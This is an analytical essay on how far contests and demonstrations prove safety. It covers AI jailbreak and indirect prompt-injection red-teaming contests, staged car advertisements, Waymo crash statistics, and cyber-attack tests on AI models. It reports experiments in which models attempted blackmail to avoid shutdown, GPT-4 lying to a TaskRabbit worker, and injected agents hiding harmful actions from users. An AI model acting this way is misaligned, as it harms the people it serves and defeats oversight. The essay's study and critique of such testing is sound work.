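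Schneier made exceptions, and they amount to a fair description of a good contest. He approved of the RSA company's public challenges to factor large numbers, because researchers already wanted to work on that problem. He approved of the American government's competition to choose a new encryption standard, in which experts were to spend years attacking 15 published candidates. His own company had entered one, called Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it, whether or not the critic broke anything. That last contest could not end with the company announcing that nobody had won. (Schneier had a stake in this comparison, of course, though his argument does not depend on it.)

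### Contests to break AI models

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its failures. With chatbots, the usual aim is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce something its maker has tried to prevent. The first very large public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. More than 2,200 visitors took 50-minute turns attacking eight companies' language models, and the top scorers won graphics cards. The organisers mainly wanted to bring a wider public into AI testing.

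Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two challenges on one kind of safeguard, with different results. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen both questions and answers for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In the first challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. However, the prototype refused so many harmless questions and was so expensive to run that Anthropic could not easily have sold it.

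The second challenge was open to everyone from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the filters could help reduce the risk, especially alongside other protections. It added that the contest had been easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told entrants how they were doing and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the week.

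Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which entrants attack models from many makers. Most now concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading email or changing computer code. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* ran for a month in the spring of 2025, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart acted as judges. The company's paper on the contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covers 22 models, all of which attackers broke.

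A later round tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in almost every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) wrote that "no model came out clean".

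| Contest | Prize money | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Graphics cards | Over 17,000 conversations | About 2,700 |
| Anthropic, prototype | Up to $15,000 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $55,000 paid | Over 300,000 chats | Four entrants, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan and UK institute, spring 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million | Over 60,000 |
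| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 |

Gray Swan has repeated the last of these contests several times in 2026. Its largest yet, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. Reflection co-sponsored the contest, so its praise is weak evidence, but the contest did use agents in the form that companies deploy.

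### Who tries, and how hard

One AI challenge in 2026 did end without a winner. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that had done best in Gray Swan's contest.

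At that earlier model's rate of 0.5%, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes, so luck does not explain the result. The newer model may be stronger, and Irarrázaval had given it explicit rules against obeying emails. But his attackers averaged three attempts each, while Gray Swan's averaged nearly 600, could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. It is therefore unclear from the 6,000 attempts whether the defence was better or the attacks were weaker.

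Skill is also very unevenly spread. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few people had a disproportionate effect on their results. They also identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. Without those four people, some of the models would have looked safer. The influence of so few people is also a reason to distrust the paper's very narrow margins of error, which are about what they would be if every attempt were an independent trial.

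The supply of good attackers may be shrinking. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, said that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If nobody wins a contest in 2027, it could be because models have improved or because people like him have moved on.

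### What a break is worth to the person who finds it

Anthropic paid $55,000 in 2025, or about $15 for each hour entrants spent, far below Schneier's $125. But people had already started when Anthropic announced the money on the third day. Schneier had allowed for this when he wrote that good analysts work on what interests them. Hobbs likewise had more to gain from fame and lock sales than from 200 guineas. A rival in the same trade may be the best challenger, because he has the skill and profits directly from the other firm's embarrassment.

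The size of a reward matters more when the finder could use the discovery. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to hand over a working jailbreak for $20,000. Rewards have since risen. OpenAI offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026), and its top payment for an ordinary security flaw reached $172,000 in November, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Higher rewards make an unclaimed prize better evidence that nobody found a flaw, but someone may still have found one and kept it secret.

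### Deadlines and access

Bramah's lock and Anthropic's filters would both have gone unbroken in a shorter contest. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it could truthfully have announced that hundreds of people had failed. In 1854 Hobbs failed to pick a lock by the Birmingham maker Edwin Cotterill within 24 hours. Cotterill was still citing that failure in 1862 as proof that his lock was secure, although Hobbs had needed more than twice that time to pick Bramah's.

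In Gray Swan's contest, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and attackers were not running out of ideas when it ended. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which nobody broke in 24 of the 37 main scenarios, had faced only about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. By the rule of three, 320 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 1%, assuming the attempts were independent.

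The more access a contest gives attackers, the more impressive it is when a system survives and the less alarming it is when one breaks. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than most criminals would have, so they describe their success rates as an upper limit for one-step attacks of this kind. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges. Contests can also give less access than they appear to. Gray Swan uses only models with their guardrails on in its public contests, and reserves some unguarded models for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI chooses who may enter its biological challenge. There are good reasons not to let strangers practise extracting weapons advice, but when the sponsor picks the entrants, outsiders have to take its word for how able the entrants were.

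### Who decides what counts as a break

Bramah's firm argued that Hobbs had not met the wording of its notice even though he had opened the lock. Anthropic's definition of success drew a similar complaint. During the public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak had counted in the first challenge, since a method that answered some of the forbidden questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic's choice was defensible, because a universal method would spare an attacker from starting again with each question. But "nobody found a universal jailbreak" is a much weaker statement than "nobody got a forbidden answer", and hurried readers could easily confuse them.

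The sponsor also controls how results are counted. Anthropic reported 339 participants in its public challenge, but its chart gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the figure apparently excludes everyone who did not pass it. Anthropic disclosed that its automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of entries, and found that correcting the grader's errors would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. It also paid the two winners who had not qualified for a prize. HackerOne helped run the event, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* matches Anthropic's account of how the four winning entries differed.

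In Gray Swan's contest, the success rate depended heavily on how a successful attack was defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the rules on what the final reply could reveal, so the headline rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, counting every harmful action raises the rate from 0.5% to roughly 2%. Both definitions are legitimate. A user whose files an agent has deleted might not care that the agent mentioned it afterwards, but a visible attack is easier to stop the next time.

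The success rate also depends on which attempts the denominator includes. The overall rate of 3.2% includes every attempt, even those that attackers abandoned after seeing the agent's reply. Including only the 67,634 attacks that people submitted for judging gives a rate of 12.8%.

### Red-teaming as theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. They reviewed industry exercises and the research literature, and found little agreement on what red-teaming is for, which version of a system to attack, who should attack it, or what should happen afterwards. They accepted that red-teaming can be useful, but objected to companies and governments presenting it as an answer to every risk of AI.

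The history of locks gives this charge some support. Bramah's prize advertised a lock for decades on the evidence of one failed attempt to pick it, and Churchill found that Victorian journalists came to suspect that lock-picking contests were as full of puffery as the advertisements they were supposed to replace. An AI developer can likewise say that hundreds of experts attacked its model, and let the public assume that the experts tried everything and the developer fixed whatever they found.

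The large contests have mostly produced bad news, and the sponsors allowed it to appear under their models' names. This is the best answer to the suspicion that the contests are designed only to reassure, since one ended with 8,648 successful attacks. Gray Swan also gave its full data to the British and American institutes, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Standing rewards avoid convenient deadlines. OpenAI offers one for safety problems, including outside text that reliably hijacks a user's agent, with no closing date on which the company could declare victory.

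This addresses the charge of fakery better than it addresses Feffer and colleagues' question about what happens afterwards. A developer can publish a poor result and release the model anyway. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of real-world security, because attackers did not spread their effort evenly.

There is some evidence that models have become harder to break. Fredrikson says that when his contests began in 2024, skilled attackers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and that developers have since made them much more robust. He sells testing to those developers, so a direct comparison is better evidence. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks from its contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the contest had not included the newer model, so none of these attacks had been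 designed to beat it.

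## Automated driving: staged films compared with fleet crash records

People watching an advertisement cannot handle the product, as outsiders can in an open challenge, so they have to trust that the test happened as shown. The leading American legal case on filmed tests concerns a shaving cream advertisement.

### A true claim with a false demonstration

Colgate-Palmolive made three television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. In each, someone spread the cream on what the announcer called "tough, dry sandpaper" and shaved it clean with one stroke of a razor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising, found that the surface was actually Plexiglas with sand on it. Sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before anyone could shave it, and on television it would have looked like plain coloured paper.

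The companies eventually stopped disputing that the commercials exaggerated the cream's speed. The Supreme Court took up the harder question of whether the film would still deceive people if the cream worked exactly as the announcer said. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Warren rejected Colgate's argument that buyers care only about what the product does. The commercials told viewers that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that they were watching it. The Court assumed that the first two statements were true and held that the third was deceptive by itself, because it gave viewers something beyond the seller's word to rely on. Warren compared it to inventing a testimonial for a good product.

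The Court was right because the film had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A razor will scrape sand off Plexiglas whether or not the cream can soften sandpaper. Colgate might have had excellent evidence in its laboratory, but anyone who became more confident in the cream because of the film was mistaken.

The ruling left advertisers free to use props that aren't presented as proof. They may film actors enjoying mashed potato that looks like ice cream, as long as they don't invite viewers to judge the ice cream's texture from the potato. Colgate's side objected that some true claims cannot be verified on television without props. Warren answered that no method of advertising suits every seller equally.

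Volvo's American distributor had the same problem in October 1990. Its commercial showed a monster truck called Bear Foot driving over a row of cars and crushing all of them except a Volvo estate. The voice-over, quoted in Baue's *Volvo Cars of North America*, presented this as a real car-crushing exhibition on 12 June. *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (Deseret News, 1990) reports that the Texas attorney general found there had been no exhibition. The film-makers had reinforced three used Volvos, first with wood and later with steel, and had removed the roof pillars from the other cars. The change to steel suggests that the wood had not been enough.

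Volvo withdrew the advertisements, apologised in newspapers and paid Texas $316,250 for its investigation. The FTC also fined Volvo and its agency, by $150,000 per advertisement according to Time (2013). A Volvo executive said that the company had learned of the alterations only about a week earlier, and that the film dramatised a real event in Vermont in 1988.

If an ordinary Volvo did survive in Vermont, the company filmed false evidence for a true story. Steel props and missing pillars guaranteed the result, no matter how strong an unaltered Volvo was. The public learned about these changes within weeks, but waited 28 years for a list of the changes to Langley's aeroplane. Even an honest repeat of the Vermont event would have shown only how well a roof withstands a truck driving over it, which is a rare cause of injury to people in cars.

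Labeling a film as fictional does not necessarily keep it from misleading viewers. In 2014 the FTC settled a case over a Nissan film, styled as a phone video, that showed a pickup truck pushing a dune buggy up a steep hill. Next TV's *Nissan Agrees Not To Keep On Truckin* reports that cables had dragged both vehicles up the hill, which was less steep than it looked, and that the FTC considered the film's opening notice that the scene was fictional insufficient. The order still allowed special effects that did not misrepresent what the truck could do, according to F&I and Showroom (2014).

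### Tesla's film of 2016

In 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X driving through California traffic. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was "driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that there had been no human input at all.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the film when he testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), he said the film did not show the Autopilot that customers could buy in 2016. Tesla had chosen the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto, and used a three-dimensional map of it. Drivers had taken over during test runs,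 and one test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park with nobody inside.

He defended the film as a picture of what Tesla could build into the system. Tesla had also warned owners to keep their hands on the wheel, and it stated on its website that Autopilot's features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Musk reportedly told staff that publicity would present the film as a sign of what was coming, but The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* points out that the caption is in the present tense.

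The defence works if the film is meant to prove only that the car could complete one mapped route unassisted. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that anybody steered the car during the final take, so the film is better evidence than Volvo's that what it shows happened. It proves little about how often the car could complete the route without help, because viewers did not know how many runs had needed a driver. Even an unreliable system will probably produce a film like this after enough private attempts.

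The testimony most undermines the inference that the cars on sale could do what the car in the film did. Tesla's customers had software that could not stop for a red light, and nothing in the caption indicated this. The shaving-cream order dealt with props that stand in for the advertised product, and unreleased software in an ordinary-looking car is arguably such a prop.

An owner who overestimates a driver-assistance system may watch the road less, so a misleading film could make the product more dangerous. American accident investigators attributed Huang's crash to his distraction and Autopilot's limitations, and criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement". These findings do not show that the film contributed to his death.

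### How many miles would be enough

The alternative to a film is a count of crashes and miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how many miles a fleet would need. For a fleet with no failures, the calculation is the rule of three with miles as the trials. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes:

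3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
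| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The test requires at least 275 million miles, and that figure assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Even a fleet that truly caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers could easily fail by chance. It would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of passing with none. Raising that chance to 87% would require a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

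Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They were right, since the company with the most evidence collected nearly all of it by carrying members of the public.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Its publicity relies heavily on crash statistics. In a recent announcement, Waymo compared its mileage to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or over 110,000 trips along Route 66.

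Waymo publishes the figures on a page it updates regularly. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024.

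Waymo's staff made this comparison, and estimating the human crash rate required most of the judgement. They used police records for all passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Even if the final human rate were double the true rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

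The comparison group includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it uses this group to measure how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are, and because nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers or for taxis. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend would want a different comparison, but careful drivers would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. The age of the cars also explains little of the difference. In an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

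Outsiders can check much of Waymo's crash record. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, which limits selective disclosure, and it publishes a list of them with its mileage. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method, including one covering 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes, and another covering 56.7 million miles. However, Waymo's researchers led those papers, and the reviewers did not examine the latest totals.

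The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64, which is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% advantage would disappear only if they had missed about two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes.

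| Area | Injury crashes, according to Waymo | Police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The two columns cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't have to match, and the institute had data on few miles driven in Austin. But the gap between the columns for San Francisco is large, and the figures for single cities look much less settled than the overall result.

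IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, because no rule requires companies to disclose it. The other robotaxi companies did not volunteer theirs, so the institute counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Buyers in Grossman's model would take the missing mileage as a bad sign, but real customers may not notice that it is missing.

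### Injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's fleet has passed the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to detect an improvement of just 20%, and the apparent improvement is far larger. An outside group found nearly the same reduction in an earlier period. The result applies to city streets that Waymo has mapped, in places with little snow.

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 58 expected and three observed. With only three crashes, the 95% range for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo uses police reports to identify these crashes and lists a case as "unknown" until it has the report. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

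The record cannot yet support a claim about deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate result for them because it has too few miles. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. The three serious crashes are therefore compatible with no deaths at all or with roughly the human average. Even a perfect record would fall just short of the 275 million miles. (At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement drops to 250 million, so a perfect record would just pass. A test this sensitive to the choice of year should not settle anything.)

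More miles will help fairly soon. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and could reach 580 million around the end of 2027. Until then, the case on deaths depends on indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the calculations for the nuclear flask, these results depend on the model's accuracy.

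Some of the publicity overstates the data. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing a serious-injury crash about every eight days. That estimate assumes each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average human, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, and the cars drive empty between rides. Quartz wrote that Waymo's cars were compared with people driving "identical routes", but Waymo had used adjusted county-wide averages.

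### Construction zones

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it starting 11 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). This was the second time that year that Waymo's freeway rides in California had been halted, according to Potter's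 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

This is all consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone doesn't appear in a crash count. Even if a fault of this kind had caused five injury crashes on city streets, the figure would have fallen only from 82.1% to 81.6%.

The average also combines every version of the software since the service began, so a new fault in the latest version would take time to change the average. The cars can also all have the same fault. When one tired driver misses a barrier, the next driver will probably see it, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. Statistical tests that treat each mile as an independent trial understate the danger from such faults.

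The regulator had a better reason to act than the video. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo's cars had entered construction zones on 18 May, and that restrictions and corrective measures had followed. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent further entries. The November incidents were strong evidence that the repair had not worked, even without an estimate of how often the cars failed. California did not restrict the service on city streets, which fits the crash record.

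Waymo's cars will stay barred from freeways until the company demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. By the rule of three, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show that they mishandle fewer than one in 1,000. Test-track trials would count towards that total only if the cones, signs and workers were arranged as unpredictably as on a real freeway.

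## AI developers' demonstrations that their models are dangerous

Several AI developers have announced that their own models can blackmail people or break into computer networks. This is odd behaviour for a seller; Waymo, for example, advertises how rarely its cars hurt anyone. Harold Brown killed dogs to discredit the alternating current sold by Edison's rival, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, too, we would expect a product's opponents to demonstrate its dangers.

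Showing that a model is dangerous can also advertise it, because the same ability can make it both dangerous and useful. A program that finds flaws in a bank's software would be valuable to both the bank and a thief. Alfred Hobbs similarly sold locks by showing that he could open his competitors'. But these demonstrations are much better at proving that a model can do harm than at measuring how often it will.

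### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published samples, including a news story about English-speaking unicorns. But it released only a much smaller version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Some researchers accused the company of hype.

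OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, researchers outside the company had released a model of the same size. Withholding a product prevents the best test of its developer's prediction. For most of the nine months between the original warning and the full release, nobody could misuse the full model, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

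### An email assistant and an affair

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on models with access to company email. In the best-known experiment, a model at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge has a goal that conflicts with the firm's new direction. The emails it reads show that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair.

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When Anthropic removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals, the models almost never did anything harmful.

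Anthropic said it knew of no such conduct in real use. It had deliberately given the models few options besides failing or doing harm, and it had placed the compromising facts close together, which may have made them hard to ignore. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

The experiment proves that ordinary commercial models can attempt blackmail without anyone telling them to. But the rate of blackmail in use is the product of two numbers:

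share of sessions that present such a situation × share of those in which the model attempts blackmail

Anthropic measured how often the model attempted blackmail in one situation, which Anthropic created by writing the emails itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often such a situation arises in actual use. If it arises in one session in 10,000, a rate of 96% implies about one blackmail attempt per 10,000 sessions. If it arises in one session in a billion, almost nobody will ever encounter it.

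Running the same scenario 100 times doesn't help much with this, just as a second identical crash wouldn't have helped much with the steel flask.

### Chimpanzees and chatbots

The best-known methodological criticism, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), came from the British government's AI Security Institute. It compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of grammar. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

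Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers were making similar mistakes. Their clearest example is a story from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4. The model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind so that he would help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing because the model could not.

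Critics objected to the blackmail scenario because its writers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also suspected that the alarm came partly from the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that dangerous. They compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show.

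The paper also anticipates the objection that a single case is enough when the worst outcome would be terrible. It replies that researchers still need to know whether the behaviour recurs, just as one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. This reply is strong against the TaskRabbit story but weak against the blackmail result, which recurred hundreds of times on models from different companies. Anthropic's runs without the threat or the conflict also provide some of the comparison the critics wanted, since they show that those pressures mattered.

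The critics also anticipated the objection that a model capable of scheming is a risk whatever its tendencies. They accepted this but considered the risk smaller, because people can control a fully compliant model by telling it what to do. Their argument holds only if the person giving the instructions means well.

The comparison with an actor is harder to settle. An executive who receives a blackmail email is no better off if the model was playing a part. But the comparison matters for predicting how often models would do this, because a model that is responding to cues in a melodramatic scenario should behave better in an ordinary office. Summerfield and colleagues did not claim that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They wanted researchers to vary the situations and count how often it occurs, which is the only way to find out how far the result extends.

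### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

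Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software first. It promised up to $100 million in free use.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, explained that the company worried mainly about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and less about the flaws themselves.

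Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate, without making clear how much humans had helped. The complaint was fair, but outsiders could check some of the claims. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had received the reports and fixed the flaws. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it matches. This stops a company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it does not show that the flaws were serious or that there were thousands of them.

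Opinions changed over the following weeks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) included accounts from people who had used the model. One found that it needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, and Cisco's security chief valued its speed and its help in reducing false alarms. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had published an alarmed explainer within days of the launch, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, in Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

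The most thorough outside review was *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It separated two skills that Anthropic's announcement had combined. For one of these, building attacks on known flaws, it pooled about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both scored near the maximum.

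The evidence on Mythos's ability to find new flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May, but those organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use of the model. If older models could have found the same flaws for the same money, the rise shows only that there was more searching. Brown's totals of electrical deaths had the same weakness, because he did not allow for the growth in wires.

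The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI tools before they tried Anthropic's Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl was an unusually hard test, though, and the three flaws Anthropic showcased made Mythos look unusually good. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's ability to find flaws was real and that its advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

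### The institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute does not sell models, but it depends on developers for access to theirs. It tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks. The first of the ranges below, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

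| Date in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

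In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

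The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Successes on The Last Ones rose from three to six, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The three successes on Cooling Tower, where every earlier attempt had failed, are better evidence of progress.

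OpenAI soon caught up, at least on this measure. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations, and that the institute considered hacking ability a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. This supports Anthropic's warning about the technology but weakens any suggestion that Mythos was unique.

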